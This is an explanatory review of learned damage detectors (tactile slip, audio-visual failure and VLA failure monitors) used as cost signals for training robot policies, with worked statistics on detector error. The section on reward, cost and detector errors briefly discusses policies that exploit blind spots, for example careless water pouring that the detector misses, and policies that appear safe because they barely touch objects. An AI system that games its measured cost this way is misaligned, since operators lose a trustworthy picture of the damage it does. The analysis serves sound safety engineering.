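# Learned detectors of drops, spills and breakage as cost signals for training robots

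## Why a robot needs to be told that it broke something

Robots that handle everyday objects increasingly learn to do so from data instead of following hand-written motions. The training signal usually measures only whether the robot finished the task, and most robots have no sensor that would register a cracked glass or a puddle. One way to fill this gap is a damage detector, a model trained on recordings of touch, sound or video to output whether a drop, spill or breakage has occurred. Engineers can feed this output into training as a cost, so the robot learns to avoid damage as well as finish the task.

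Suppose a robot arm puts a glass in the right place on a table but sets it down too fast and cracks its base. The scoring program compares only the glass's position with the target, so it still awards full marks. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a robot is rewarded for placing a cup of water in the right spot but not penalized for spilling the water on electronics on the table.

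An episode is one such attempt, from the starting position to success or time-out. The policy is the learned program that turns the robot's observations into actions. The reward is the number the learner receives for completing the task, and the cost is a separate number for harm done along the way. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). *VLSA* (2025) defines these as single systems that combine image processing, language understanding and control to map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions.

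Robots often earn full reward while breaking safety rules, at least in simulation. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, ran nine policies through simulated kitchen tasks and then checked every episode against safety rules, such as a 200-newton limit on contact force. Depending on the policy, 38% to 56% of the successful episodes broke at least one rule. Breaking a rule doesn't necessarily mean damaging something, and raising the force limit to 500 newtons cut the average share from 45.9% to 25.5%. In a small trial on a real arm, one author labelled the videos and found 4 unsafe episodes among 26 successes, counting an episode as unsafe if the robot visibly shifted or tipped a neighbouring object or lost its grip on the target.

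Two other groups found the same gap using different measures. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) reports that GR00T, a VLA from Nvidia, opened a simulated microwave door in 92% of its attempts but did so without damage in only 4%. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports violations in 6% to 21% of successful episodes, even among policies fine-tuned on safe demonstrations. The gap seems to exist regardless of what one counts as damage or a violation and which policy one tests, but its size depends heavily on both.

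### Why damage resists a formula

Some safety rules reduce to geometry. To keep an arm away from a wall, a program computes the distance between them from the joint angles and a map, and requires it to stay above some margin. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes failures that don't reduce to geometry, such as spilled liquid, as "hard—if not impossible—to write down by hand", although anyone can recognise them in a picture.

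Part of the trouble is that the arm's own state doesn't contain the answer. A robot that has just put down a cracked glass can have exactly the same joint angles as one that has put down an intact glass. Fan and colleagues went through the signals behind their safety rules and asked what a physical robot would need in order to measure each one:

- The tilt of a held object follows from the angle of the wrist, as long as the object doesn't slip in the grip.
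- The movement of a neighbouring object has no route through the joints at all and needs external tracking.
- A collision between two objects on the table (a pushed bottle knocking into a glass, say) escapes every sensor mounted on the robot.
- Spilled contents need new instrumentation even in the simulator.

Rules of this kind also need exceptions. Fan and colleagues use a tilt above 15° as a proxy for spilling, but have to suspend the rule when the task is to slide a bottle into a wine rack.

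In a simulator the programmer has access to every force and position, and formulas for damage become possible. Balaji and colleagues give each object a health of 100. At every time step their software takes the contact forces on each part of the object and splits them into a component along the part's acceleration, F∥, which is large in an impact, and a component across it, F⊥, which is large in a squeeze. It then subtracts from the health

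damage = Λ · max(αF∥ + βF⊥ − E, 0)

Here α and β set how sensitive the object is to impacts and to squeezing, E is the load it can bear unharmed, and Λ sets how fast damage builds up beyond that load. A brittle object gets a low E and a high Λ. Someone has to choose these numbers by hand for each object, so the formula depends heavily on human judgement even with perfect information. The health value is also available only in simulation. When the team moved its policies to a real arm, it relied on visible outcomes instead, such as whether a bottle toppled or water landed on a laptop.

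People make that kind of judgement at a glance, so one way to build a detector is to have them mark which recordings show damage and train a classifier on their labels. Nakamura and colleagues did this with images labelled safe or unsafe. A newer shortcut is to describe the damage in words to a pretrained model. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives a judge model a written list of failures that includes toppling, spilling and breakage.

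A robot can also learn what to avoid without examples of damage. For instance, a kitchen robot should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) infer such rules from what expert demonstrators avoid. They acknowledge that an inferred rule tends to forbid everything the experts merely happened not to do, so they narrow it by using demonstrations from many different tasks. Training a detector on actual spills avoids guessing which omissions matter, but somebody has to supply and label the spills.

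### Reward, cost and the multiplier

The standard way to use a cost in training is constrained reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error under a budget. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write the problem as

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the total reward that the policy π can expect in an episode, J_C(π) is the total cost it can expect, and d is the budget. If an episode costs 1 when something breaks and 0 otherwise, J_C is simply the share of episodes with a breakage, and d = 0.01 allows one in a hundred.

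To solve it, the training program folds both numbers into one objective, J − λJ_C. The weight λ is the multiplier. After each batch of episodes the program estimates the cost from what happened in the batch and updates the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, old λ + K · (measured cost − d))

Suppose the budget is 0.01 and 30 of the last 1,000 episodes ended in a breakage. The measured cost is 0.03, so the penalty weight λ rises by 0.02K, where K is the step size, and each breakage now counts more against the reward. If only 5 of the next 1,000 episodes end in a breakage, λ falls by 0.005K. It never drops below zero, because a negative λ would reward the robot for breaking things. λ settles when the measured cost equals the budget, or at zero if the policy stays within the budget without a penalty.

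In effect, λ is a running total of how far past costs have exceeded the budget, so it reacts slowly. It keeps climbing for as long as cost exceeds the budget, and it's still high when the cost comes down. Stooke and colleagues saw cost overshoot the limit or swing around it in most of their simulated test environments. On a real robot, an overshoot would mean more broken glasses than the budget allows. Stooke and colleagues damped the swings by adding two terms to the update, one that responds to the current excess and one that responds to how fast the cost is rising.

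A simpler option is to subtract damage from the reward with a fixed weight. Balaji and colleagues did this with their simulated damage values, and the share of safe completions on a task of moving a cup of water rose from 20% to 100%. *SafeDojo* (2026), which applies the multiplier rule to a VLA, argues that a fixed weight makes the result depend on a hand-picked number and doesn't enforce a limit. According to *ShieldVLA* (2026), however, the multiplier rule often leaves some violations in place or makes the policy too cautious.

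Excess caution is easy to mistake for safety. The VLAs that Peng and colleagues tested without fine-tuning appeared 78% to 83% safe but completed almost none of the tasks. Between half and four-fifths of that apparent safety came from episodes where the robot never touched a relevant object. We therefore can't judge a robot's safety from a low cost without also checking its reward.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

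All of this assumes that the measured cost is right, but a cost that comes from a detector is sometimes wrong. Several standard terms help describe these errors. Recall is the share of real damage events that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is how often damage really occurs, per episode or per step. Precision is the share of flags that are real damage events. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

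Take an invented detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, and apply it to 2,000 episodes, once with damage in half of them and once with damage in 1%:

| | Balanced test set | 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Damage, flagged | 900 | 18 |
| Damage, missed | 100 | 2 |
| Harmless, flagged | 100 | 198 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 900 | 1,782 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
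| Precision | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| F1 score | 0.90 | 0.15 |

Both columns describe the same detector. When damage is rare, there are so many harmless episodes that wrongly flagging a tenth of them produces far more false flags than true ones, and eleven flags in twelve are false. For even half the flags to be real at a 1% base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

Published scores mostly come from conditions like those in the left-hand column. *Multimodal Detection and Identification of Robot Manipulation Failures* (Inceoglu, Aksoy and Sariel, 2023) reports an F1 score of 0.87 for detecting failures, and its dataset has 173 failures in 324 recordings, a base rate of 53%. Including that many failures is sensible when failures are scarce, but the resulting dataset can't show whether a detector is good enough for rare events. Even a detector that raised no false alarms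 on the 151 successful recordings could, by the usual 95% confidence bound, have an actual false positive rate of up to about 2%. At that rate, most of its flags would be false if the base rate were 1%.

The base rate also changes during training, because training is meant to lower it, and the detector's precision falls with it. In the real-arm trials of Balaji and colleagues, a policy trained without damage information behaved unsafely in 75% of attempts, and one trained on filtered, safer data did so in 15%. The hypothetical detector would have a precision of 96% on the first policy and 61% on the second. If damage fell to 1% of episodes, its precision would be 8%. Damage is rarer still when counted per step. If one episode in a hundred contains one bad step, and each episode has 200 steps, then one step in 20,000 is bad.

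### Stopping, reporting and scoring

How much these errors matter depends on what the detector is for. Inceoglu and colleagues give three reasons to detect failures, which are to keep the robot and its surroundings intact, to recover soon afterwards, and to learn to avoid failures in the long run. These correspond roughly to using the detector to stop the robot immediately, report the damage afterwards, and score episodes for training.

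Preventing a spill requires intervening early, because some states lead to a spill no matter what the robot does next. Nakamura and colleagues therefore built a filter that predicts spills and overrides the policy when one is coming. Hard contacts leave even less time. In the simulations of Fan and colleagues, the longest stretch above the force limit typically lasted between one and four control steps, or 50 to 200 milliseconds, with little sign of it beforehand. Even a perfectly accurate detector can't prevent the damage if it recognises a broken glass one second late.

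A late report can still be useful, because someone has to wipe up the spill or take the torn package off the line. Peng and colleagues describe a monitor in simulation that only reports. It "observes and never intervenes", so the episode continues unchanged after a violation. If a person checks each flag before acting on it, false alarms waste that person's time but do little other harm.

When the detector's scores are used for training, they can arrive even later. The multiplier is updated only after a batch of episodes ends, so the detector can process the complete recording, including what happened after the event. Much damage also persists. In the episodes that Fan and colleagues examined, a neighbouring object that the robot had pushed out of place typically stayed displaced for more than 40 steps, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* instructs its judge model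 to count a toppled object as a failure even after the robot has moved away. But a single cost at the end of an episode doesn't identify the action that caused it, so learning may take longer, and a bottle that has rolled behind the furniture won't be in the last frame.

Systematic detector errors distort training more than random ones. If a detector misses one spill in ten at random, every kind of spill still incurs most of its cost, so training doesn't favour one kind over another. But if it misses every spill of clear water and catches every spill of coffee, spilling water adds nothing to the measured cost. Training favours high reward at low measured cost, so careless pouring of water survives, and may well spread if it saves time. The multiplier doesn't prevent this, because it settles when the measured cost matches the budget, whatever the true rate of damage is (a later section works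 out how much measured cost and true damage can differ). False alarms also do harm. If the detector flags every firm contact as a collision, a policy can reduce its measured cost by hardly touching anything.

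## Slip felt by tactile sensors

A drop usually begins with a slip. A cup starts to slide against a robot's fingertips before it leaves the hand, and a fingertip sensor can detect this while there is still time to tighten the grip. Slip is therefore one of the earliest warnings of a drop, but a cup that slides a millimetre and stops is undamaged.

### How a grip fails

Xiang, Wang and Yuan (2027), in *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation*, a review of the field, define slip as relative motion between an object and the robot at the surface where they touch. In the textbook model, Coulomb's law of friction, a contact holds as long as

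F_t ≤ μ · F_n

Here F_n is the force that presses the finger into the object, F_t is the force along the surface, and μ is the coefficient of friction, which depends on the two materials. Suppose two fingers hold a 300-gram mug. Gravity pulls it down with about 3 newtons, so each finger carries 1.5 newtons along its surface. If μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 3 newtons. If the mug is wet and μ drops to 0.3, each finger has to press with at least 5 newtons, and a robot that still presses with 3 newtons will drop the mug.

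A robot could calculate when an object will slip if it knew the precise forces and friction coefficients, but Xiang and colleagues point out that these are often unavailable. Most systems therefore infer slip from side effects such as vibration, tiny movements of the object or stretching of the fingertip's surface.

Coulomb's law also treats the contact as a single point that either sticks or slides. A soft fingertip touches an object over an area, which starts to slide in stages. In incipient slip, part of the contact (typically near the edge) slides while the rest sticks. In gross slip, the whole contact slides. A detector that catches incipient slip gives the robot more time to react, since the object as a whole has hardly moved. No sharp line separates the two, so anyone who labels recordings has to decide where slip starts.

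### What each kind of sensor records

In a camera-based gel sensor, a small camera films the back of a soft pad. Hu, Venkatesh and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Detect Slip through Tactile Estimation of the Contact Force Field*, used a pad with 63 black dots, filmed at 25 frames per second. While the grip holds, the object drags the gel sideways and the dots shift by similar amounts. When the object starts to slip, the shifts become uneven. The team measured this unevenness as entropy. They sorted the 63 shifts by length into 15 bins and computed

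E = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of dots in bin i. If every dot shifts by the same amount, one bin holds them all and E is zero. The more the lengths spread out, the higher E gets. Entropy also rises when the finger first touches an object and stays up during a firm grip, so the classifier received its rate of change as well.

*Slip detection for grasp stabilisation with a multi-fingered tactile robot hand* (James and Lepora, 2020) used TacTip fingertips, which have a rubbery skin with 30 pins on the inside and a camera that tracks the pins at 60 frames per second. The change in each pin's position between frames gives its velocity. Pins tend to move together when an object slides across the skin, but a threshold on their average velocity detected slip with an F1 score of only 0.75, partly because the pins also jump when the finger first makes contact. A support vector machine, a classifier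 that draws a boundary between two groups of examples, reached 0.97 when given the velocity of each pin separately.

Vibration sensors pick up the shaking that friction produces, like the squeak of a finger on glass. An accelerometer or a contact microphone takes thousands of readings per second and can sit inside the finger, away from the contact surface. But the robot's motors, the closing gripper and a knock on the table also produce vibrations.

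These older classifiers scored well on familiar objects. Hu and colleagues report 95.6% accuracy on ten objects, but they pooled all the samples before splitting them into training and test sets, so samples from the same grasp may have ended up in both. Accuracy was 94% and 87% on two new objects. On a third, a book, accuracy fell to 72% and recall to 59%.

The labels of that period were also unreliable. Hu and colleagues relied on human judgement to find the frame where slip began. Kitouni, Khoramshahi and Perdereau (2023), in *A model-free approach to fingertip slip and disturbance detection for grasp stability*, report about 96% accuracy for a magnetic skin on a multi-fingered hand, but their classifier detects "unstable" contact, a class that includes slip, lost contact and the time before the finger has touched anything. A simple force threshold would recognise the last of these. They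 also acknowledge that some labels are wrong, for example when the object rests briefly between two pushes.

James and Lepora then had a single finger respond when its classifier detected slip, and the results show that speed matters as much as accuracy. The finger held an object on a low-friction rail while the robot slowly withdrew until the object slipped. In 50 trials, the finger pressed harder as soon as the classifier labelled one frame as slip. It reacted too early in 20% of these trials and dropped the object in 6%. In another 50 trials, it waited for two such frames in a row, which eliminated the false triggers but raised drops to 28%. The classifier had detected all of those slips, but the extra wait of a sixtieth of a second left the finger too little time to stop the object.

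### SlipSense

Researchers rarely report this delay, according to *SlipSense* (Jian, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). The team, at the chipmaker Analog Devices, built a fingertip sensor with a 32-by-32 grid of pressure-sensing elements, read 240 times per second, and an accelerometer that detects vibration, read 8,000 times per second. The grid measures only how hard the object presses, not the force along the surface.

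A small image-processing network turns each pressure map into 128 numbers. The model converts the vibration signal into a spectrogram, which shows the vibration's strength at each frequency, and a network pretrained on audio turns this into another 128 numbers. If several fingers have sensors, the model keeps the largest value of each number across fingers, so the same model works with two or three fingers. An attention step then relates each signal to the recent history of the other. Finally, the model classifies the current frame as no contact, contact without slip, or slip, using only the last 60 frames (a quarter of a second).

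Combining the signals helps because they fail in different situations. A detector using only the pressure grid mistakes a change of grip for slip, and one using only the accelerometer reacts to the gripper shaking after it opens. On new objects, each signal alone gave an F1 score of 81% to 82% (averaged over the three classes), and the two together gave 96%.

To produce slip, the team clamped one end of an object in a motorised test stand, and an operator closed a hand-operated gripper around the other end. The operator first varied the grip force, so the recordings also contained pressure changes without slip. Then the stand pulled the object upward through the gripper at one of five speeds between 2 and 18 millimetres per second. Since the objects didn't stretch, the stand's movement equalled the slip. The team labelled every frame as slip from when the stand had moved 0.07 millimetres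 until it stopped.

These labels come from an instrument that is independent of the tactile sensor, which makes them much better than a person's guess from video. The team recorded 1.4 million frames with 37 objects, including cables, connectors and tools, and kept nine objects out of training. It also added recordings in which the stand or the gripper moved without any slip. The model trained only on the hand-operated gripper, but the team tested it on a robot hand as well:

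| Test condition | F1 score | False positive rate | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects, same gripper | 96.8% | 1.3% | 2 frames |
| New objects, same gripper | 95.8% | 1.6% | 1.5 frames |
| New objects, different part of the finger | 94.6% | 2.0% | 3 frames |
| New objects, robot hand, two fingers | 94.4% | 1.1% | 3 frames |
| New objects, robot hand, three fingers | 87.2% | 3.1% | 5 frames |

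With the original gripper, the model detected 76% of slips within 21 milliseconds of their onset, plus about 2 milliseconds of computing time. Slow slips took longest to detect, but these delays are less worrying because the object moves so little. At 2 millimetres per second, the longest delay was 0.44 seconds, in which the object moved less than a millimetre. Multiplying the longest delay at each of the five speeds by that speed gives at most about 2 millimetres of sliding before detection.

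The false positive rate needs more caution because it is measured per frame. At 240 frames per second, a rate of 1.6% would produce about 38 false slip frames in ten seconds of secure holding. If a training program penalized each one, even a flawless policy would be penalized. Slip also makes up 24% of the frames in this dataset, far more than in careful handling. If only one frame in a thousand contained slip, the detector's precision would be about 6% at best. The errors probably cluster, for instance around the start and end of a slip, so there would be fewer separate alarms than false frames. A program could also ignore isolated flags, but this would add the kind of delay that caused so many drops with James and Lepora's finger.

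### A hundred induced slips

Jian and colleagues also connected the detector to the robot hand, so that the fingers moved inward and pressed harder whenever the detector flagged slip. In 100 trials with 10 new objects, four operators made the objects slip by twisting them or pulling them up, down or at an angle. The detector caught all 100 slips without a false alarm, although its training data contained only straight vertical sliding. The hand kept hold of the object in 95 trials and reached its peak force about 50 milliseconds after detection. In the five failures, the hand had gripped a cable near the edge of the sensor, and the inward movement pushed the cable out.

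Detecting all 100 of 100 slips is a strong result, which puts the true miss rate for slips of this kind below about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Detection takes up to 23 milliseconds, and the grip takes another 50 to reach peak force. In those 73 milliseconds, an object in free fall drops 26 millimetres, roughly the length of the sensing pad. A partial grip slows the fall, but a sudden and complete loss of grip would leave the hand very little margin.

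The trials provide much weaker evidence about false alarms. An operator caused a slip in every trial, so the detector could only raise a false alarm in the short time before the pull. If each trial included five seconds of steady holding, the total would be 500 seconds, and zero false alarms in that time would still be compatible with a true rate of about 20 per hour. To show with the same confidence that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm per eight-hour shift, the team would need 24 hours of ordinary use without a false alarm.

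Ordinary use would also include events that these trials left out, such as an arm accelerating with its load or a held box scraping along a shelf. Jian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet measured performance while the robot is manipulating something. They report no false alarms when a person held the gripper in a free hand, but don't say how long this lasted. Another of their experiments suggests that vibrations from unfamiliar hardware can cause false alarms. During training, they normalised the vibration data and hid parts of it at random to keep the model from relying on the sound of one particular gripper. Without this step, the false positive rate rose only from 1.6% to 1.9% on the original gripper, but from 1.1% to 11.3% on the two-fingered robot grasp.

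### VibeAct and the moving object

In *VibeAct*, Mao, Yoo and colleagues (2026) used slip estimates in a trained policy. They put two contact microphones into each fingertip of a four-fingered hand and trained a network to estimate whether each finger has just made a new contact, whether it is slipping, and how fast.

The labels came from a simulator. The team recorded the positions of the hand and the object while a person steered the robot, then replayed the movements in a virtual copy of the scene. The program marked slip wherever the virtual fingertip slid along the object at more than 5 millimetres per second. This saves a great deal of manual labelling, but the virtual copy is never exact. When the team checked the labels on an object held securely while the arm moved, a case where a damage detector should not signal, the program had wrongly marked slip in 20% of the frames.

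On new recordings of moving objects, the network reached an F1 score of 0.913 for slip but only 0.597 for the onset of contact. Part of this gap comes from the base rates. Slip was present in 59% of the data and new contact in only 6%, so a detector that always predicted the event would score about 0.74 for slip and 0.12 for contact. New contacts are also so brief that a prediction slightly early or late counts as wrong, whereas sliding lasts long enough that small timing errors matter less. Drops and cracks are also rare and brief, so the lower score is probably the better guide to how hard they are to detect from vibration.

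Mao and colleagues first trained the network on five hours of recordings of objects bolted to a table. Such recordings are quick to collect, but on moving objects this version scored 0.781 for slip and 0.384 for contact onset. The slip score is only slightly better than that of always answering "slip". Further training on less than two hours of recordings of moving objects produced the final scores. A high score on a test rig may therefore be weak evidence of how well a detector will perform in a working hand, at least until it has trained on some data from that setting.

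The team then trained policies in simulation for eight tasks, such as turning a screwdriver or flipping a phone in the hand. The policies observed contact and slip, alongside joint positions and a 3D image of the scene. Average success rose from 22% without touch to 51% with it. On three tasks with the real hand, where the microphone network supplied the contact and slip estimates, the average rose from 27% to 65%.

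However, the reward penalized drops but not slip. The simulator detected drops from the object's position. Allowing slip makes sense for these tasks, because a hand can't shift its grip on an object without some sliding.

### Slip as a stand-in for damage

A slip detector might still be useful as a cost signal because slip comes before many drops, so the learner gets feedback much earlier than it would from a broken cup. Slips are also more common than drops, so a policy could learn from them without breaking many things.

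Most detected slips may do no harm. In the SlipSense trials, 100 slips led to 5 lost objects, so treating every slip as a drop would have given a precision of 5%. This figure is a little unfair to the detector because the hand was controlled to save the object, but a competent policy would do the same. On a hand with several fingers, slip at one finger is even weaker evidence of a drop. James and Lepora found that some fingers can slip before the object begins to fall, which made their labels less reliable because they were based on the object's movement. Their F1 score was 0.97 for a single finger and 0.83 for the whole hand.

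Some tasks require slip. Xiang and colleagues mention robots that deliberately slide their fingers along an object's surface, and in VibeAct's recordings of ordinary handling, the fingers were slipping more than half the time. A policy penalized for every slip would do worse at such tasks or avoid them.

A slip signal also misses damage from squeezing too hard. A robot may crack an egg without ever letting it slip, and a policy can reduce a slip cost by squeezing harder. In *FORTH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual test of slip detectors, which measures detection rate, delay and false positives, because it "scores the detector while the force it commands can stay wrong."

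They illustrate this with a thin hollow box that starts to deform permanently at 2.8 newtons. A simple controller that keeps tightening its grip reached 22.4 newtons and crushed the box. Their own controller, which makes limited corrections when slip exceeds a fixed threshold, peaked at 0.8 newtons and left the box intact. Each controller was run only once, and the simple one could never loosen its grip, so the size of the difference doesn't mean much. But the criticism also applies to SlipSense. Its 95 successes count objects that stayed in the hand, which doesn't show that the grip was gentle, since a cable survives a squeeze that would crush a paper cup.

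None of these works uses a learned slip detector to penalize a policy during training. Xiang and colleagues write that reinforcement learning most often uses touch as an observation. They describe one page-turning policy whose reward depended on how closely the robot's touch signals matched those of human demonstrators, but this is different from penalizing slip.

There are also practical reasons for this. A simulator provides the slip speed directly, so a learned detector would only add errors. A detector becomes useful when training on a real robot, but there, according to the review, tactile sensors are fragile and wear out under repeated contact. If a sensor's readings drift during training, the measured cost drifts too, and to the learning algorithm this is indistinguishable from a change in the robot's behaviour.

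The cost signal might work better if it penalized only slip that ends in lost contact while the gripper is supposed to be holding on. SlipSense already distinguishes slip from no contact, so in principle it could supply both parts of that signal. Deliberate sliding and quick recoveries would not be penalized, but crushing would still need a separate cost. A fingertip sensor also can't detect whether a dropped cup landed on a cushion or a tiled floor.

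## Drops, collisions and spills at a table, seen and heard

A fingertip sensor can't measure an object that has left the gripper, so the robot needs a camera or a microphone to detect what happens next. In *FINO-Net*, Inceoglu, Aksoy and colleagues (2020) recorded a humanoid robot succeeding and failing at simple tabletop actions, and trained a neural network to distinguish successes from failures using colour images, depth images and sound. Their dataset, FAILURE, was the only public collection of robot failures recorded with several kinds of sensor that they knew of. In 2023 the group enlarged it and labelled the failures by type, with separate labels for spills and overturned objects.

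### Five actions, 324 recordings

The robot was a Baxter, a two-armed humanoid with a two-finger gripper. It had a microphone on its lower torso and a camera on its head that records colour and also measures how far away each point in the picture is. Inceoglu and colleagues kept 225 of the original 229 recordings and added 99:

| Action | Success | Collision | Miss | Overflow | Spill | Overturned |
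|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put in a container | 44 | 33 | 7 | – | – | – |
| Pour | 50 | – | – | 25 | 20 | – |
| Push | 30 | 2 | 6 | – | – | 23 |
| Pick and place | 15 | 23 | 7 | – | – | 2 |
| Stack a tower | 13 | 19 | 2 | – | – | 3 |
| Total | 152 | 77 | 22 | 25 | 20 | 28 |

(One pour counts as a success here and as a failure in the group's other tally, which is why the types add up to 172 failures and not 173.)

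In an overflow, the target container fills up and runs over. In a spill, the contents land on the table although the container isn't full. A collision affects objects besides the one the robot is handling. An overturned object is one that tips over by itself while the robot is handling it. In a miss, the robot fails to touch or grasp the object.

These are small numbers for training a neural network, even though more than half of the recordings are failures. The group used 70% of the recordings for training and 20% for testing, so the network was trained on about 14 spills and tested on about four.

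### From frames and sound to a verdict

Before the network processes a video, a program uses the depth readings to discard frames in which the robot's arm blocks the view of the table. It then randomly picks four frames from the approach and four from the retreat as the network's input, so the network mostly compares the table before and after the action. The network receives each colour frame stacked on its depth frame as one image. Convolutional layers extract visual patterns, and recurrent layers carry information from one frame to the next.

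The sound takes a separate path. The program cuts the recording into windows of 32 milliseconds and computes how strong each frequency is within each window. It then groups the frequencies into bands on the mel scale, which imitates human hearing. One common formula for converting a frequency f in hertz to mels is

m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700)

On the mel scale, the step from 100 to 200 hertz spans 133 mels, while the step from 4,000 to 4,100 hertz spans only 24. Bands of equal width in mels therefore cover more hertz at higher frequencies. The logarithms of the energy in each band form a curve, and a cosine transform summarises its shape in a few numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. FINO-Net uses 20 of them per window. A clatter spreads its energy over many more bands than a motor's hum does, so their coefficients differ.

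A second network of convolutional layers processes the coefficients. Only after this, the program joins the outputs of the two networks into one list of numbers, and two final layers use that list to compute the result. This approach, called late fusion, suits data as different as pictures and sound because each network can first find patterns in its own kind of data.

The group had already used the same coefficients in *Comparative Assessment of Sensing Modalities on Manipulation Failure Detection* (Inceoglu, Ince and colleagues, 2018), which compared sound with vision and with the robot's internal sensors. There, a support vector machine classified sounds as drop, collision, idle or the robot's own noise. FINO-Net instead predicts success or failure directly from the coefficients. This loses some useful information for our purposes, since a detected drop is closer to a damage event than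 a failed action is. The 2023 labels have no separate class for drops, although the group had counted a dropped object as a failure from the start. Even the older classifier had no class for breaking glass, which has a distinct sound.

### What sound adds

The group trained versions of the network on each sensor alone and on combinations. The table gives their F1 scores for detecting failures:

| Input | 2020, 229 recordings | 2023, 324 recordings |
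|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Depth | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Sound | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Colour and depth | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Colour, depth and sound | 0.99 | 0.87 |

Sound was the best single sensor in 2020 and the worst in 2023, but adding it to the images considerably improved the result both times, probably because it captures what the camera misses. The arm often blocks the camera at the moment of contact, and eight frames can easily miss a fall that lasts a fraction of a second. The microphone records continuously and doesn't need a line of sight. Depth adds little to colour because both are recorded from the same place at the same moments.

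Sound also causes errors. Most contact between objects is audible whether or not anything has gone wrong, and pouring pasta into a pan is noisy even when it goes well. The group ran the network on a sequence of three actions in which the robot successfully put an object into a container but knocked that container against another one. The version with sound wrongly reported a failure, while the version without it was correct. The robot's motors add noise too, and according to *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* (2026), a robot that handles objects has to catch brief sounds exactly when its own mechanics are loudest.

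### How much weight the scores can bear

The 2023 score of 0.87, though lower, is more trustworthy than the 2020 score of 0.99. In 2020 the group had no separate validation set and reported the highest score it obtained after early stopping, so it apparently used the test results to choose when to stop training. In 2023 it chose the model on separate validation data. The 2023 network also started from random weights, whereas the 2020 network started from weights pretrained on a large image collection.

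The test set was probably very small. A fifth of 324 recordings would be about 65, but every recall reported in 2023 is a multiple of 1/37, so the scores seem to come from 37 recordings. If so, the full network was right on 32 of them, the version with colour and depth on 28, and the one with sound alone on 24. Adding sound to colour and depth therefore gained four correct answers. Always answering "failure" would have been right on about 20. A score of 32 out of 37 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 72% and 94%.

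The score also depends on which frames are chosen. When the group drew 50 different sets of frames from each recording, the average F1 score was 0.81 with sound and 0.73 without it. So the 0.87 came from a lucky choice of frames, but the gain from sound was about the same. That gain could still be specific to those few recordings.

The full network classified the type of failure with an F1 score of 0.80. Some of this may come from recognising the action rather than the accident. Spills and overflows happened only during pouring, and 23 of the 28 overturned objects had been pushed. Always guessing the most common failure for the action that failed would be correct in 123 of 172 cases (72%).

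The network's confusions are fairly harmless when its output is used as a cost signal. It mixed up spills with overflows, because both leave the contents on the table, and collisions with overturned objects, because both leave things displaced. If spills and overflows carry the same penalty, confusing them doesn't change the signal. However, the poured material consisted of loose pieces. A thin film of clear water on a table is much harder to see, and finding it requires a detector that works pixel by pixel.

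### One verdict per action

FINO-Net takes only about 10 milliseconds to compute a result, but in 2020 its results were most reliable once more than 80% of the action was over, when the arm had retreated from the scene. Results that late can be used to score an episode but not to stop a fall.

A verdict at the end also doesn't identify which movement caused the accident. Suppose a robot grips a bottle too high at step 40, carries it across the table and knocks over a glass with it at step 150. The sound recording contains the time of the crash to within a few hundredths of a second, and a detector that reported that time would help somewhat. But it would still identify step 150 instead of step 40, when the robot made the mistake.

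If the robot performs several actions in a row, someone also has to first cut the recording into separate actions. In the group's three-action test, each action got its own verdict. Longer tasks in which the robot moves fluidly from one action to the next may have no clear places to cut.

### Detectors inside the policy

Much of the work since 2025 monitors the policy instead of the table. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) relies on the observation that a VLA's internal state differs between runs that are going well and those that are failing. At each step, a small network takes the numbers in the VLA's last layer, just before the VLA turns them into an action, and converts them into a failure score. In one version, the scores add up over time, and training pushes the total up in failed runs and down in successful ones. The only label is whether the run completed its task, so nobody has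 to mark when it went wrong.

The team set the alarm threshold using conformal prediction, a method that derives limits from past data. They recorded how high the score rose in successful runs and placed the threshold so that only a chosen share of such runs, say 10%, would cross it. That share is guaranteed only if new successful runs resemble the recorded ones, and they may not on a new task.

Gu and colleagues measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. The detector's two versions averaged 77 and 78 on simulated tasks not seen in training. On a real arm with 13 tasks and 60 runs of each, no method they tried exceeded 64 on unseen tasks. They suspect that failures in the real tasks were too varied to share a common pattern.

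The team also had to correct for run length in the simulated data. The simulator ends a run as soon as the task succeeds but lets a failing run continue until time-out, so a detector could have separated the two perfectly just by counting steps. To prevent this, the team compared scores at the same step for all runs of a task. A damage detector trained on recordings of unequal length could also learn to rely on length instead of signs of damage.

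Later detectors have improved on these scores, at least in simulation. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the VLA's commands, not its internal state. It measures how large the commands are and how much the policy revises its plan from one moment to the next. In the first quarter of a run on unseen tasks, it averaged a ROC-AUC of 74, compared with 65 for the stronger version of SAFE. On familiar tasks, SAFE sometimes scored higher. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) combines commands with internal features and was tested under changes such as a moved camera or different lighting. After 60 actions it scored 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.81 for both ActProbe and SAFE.

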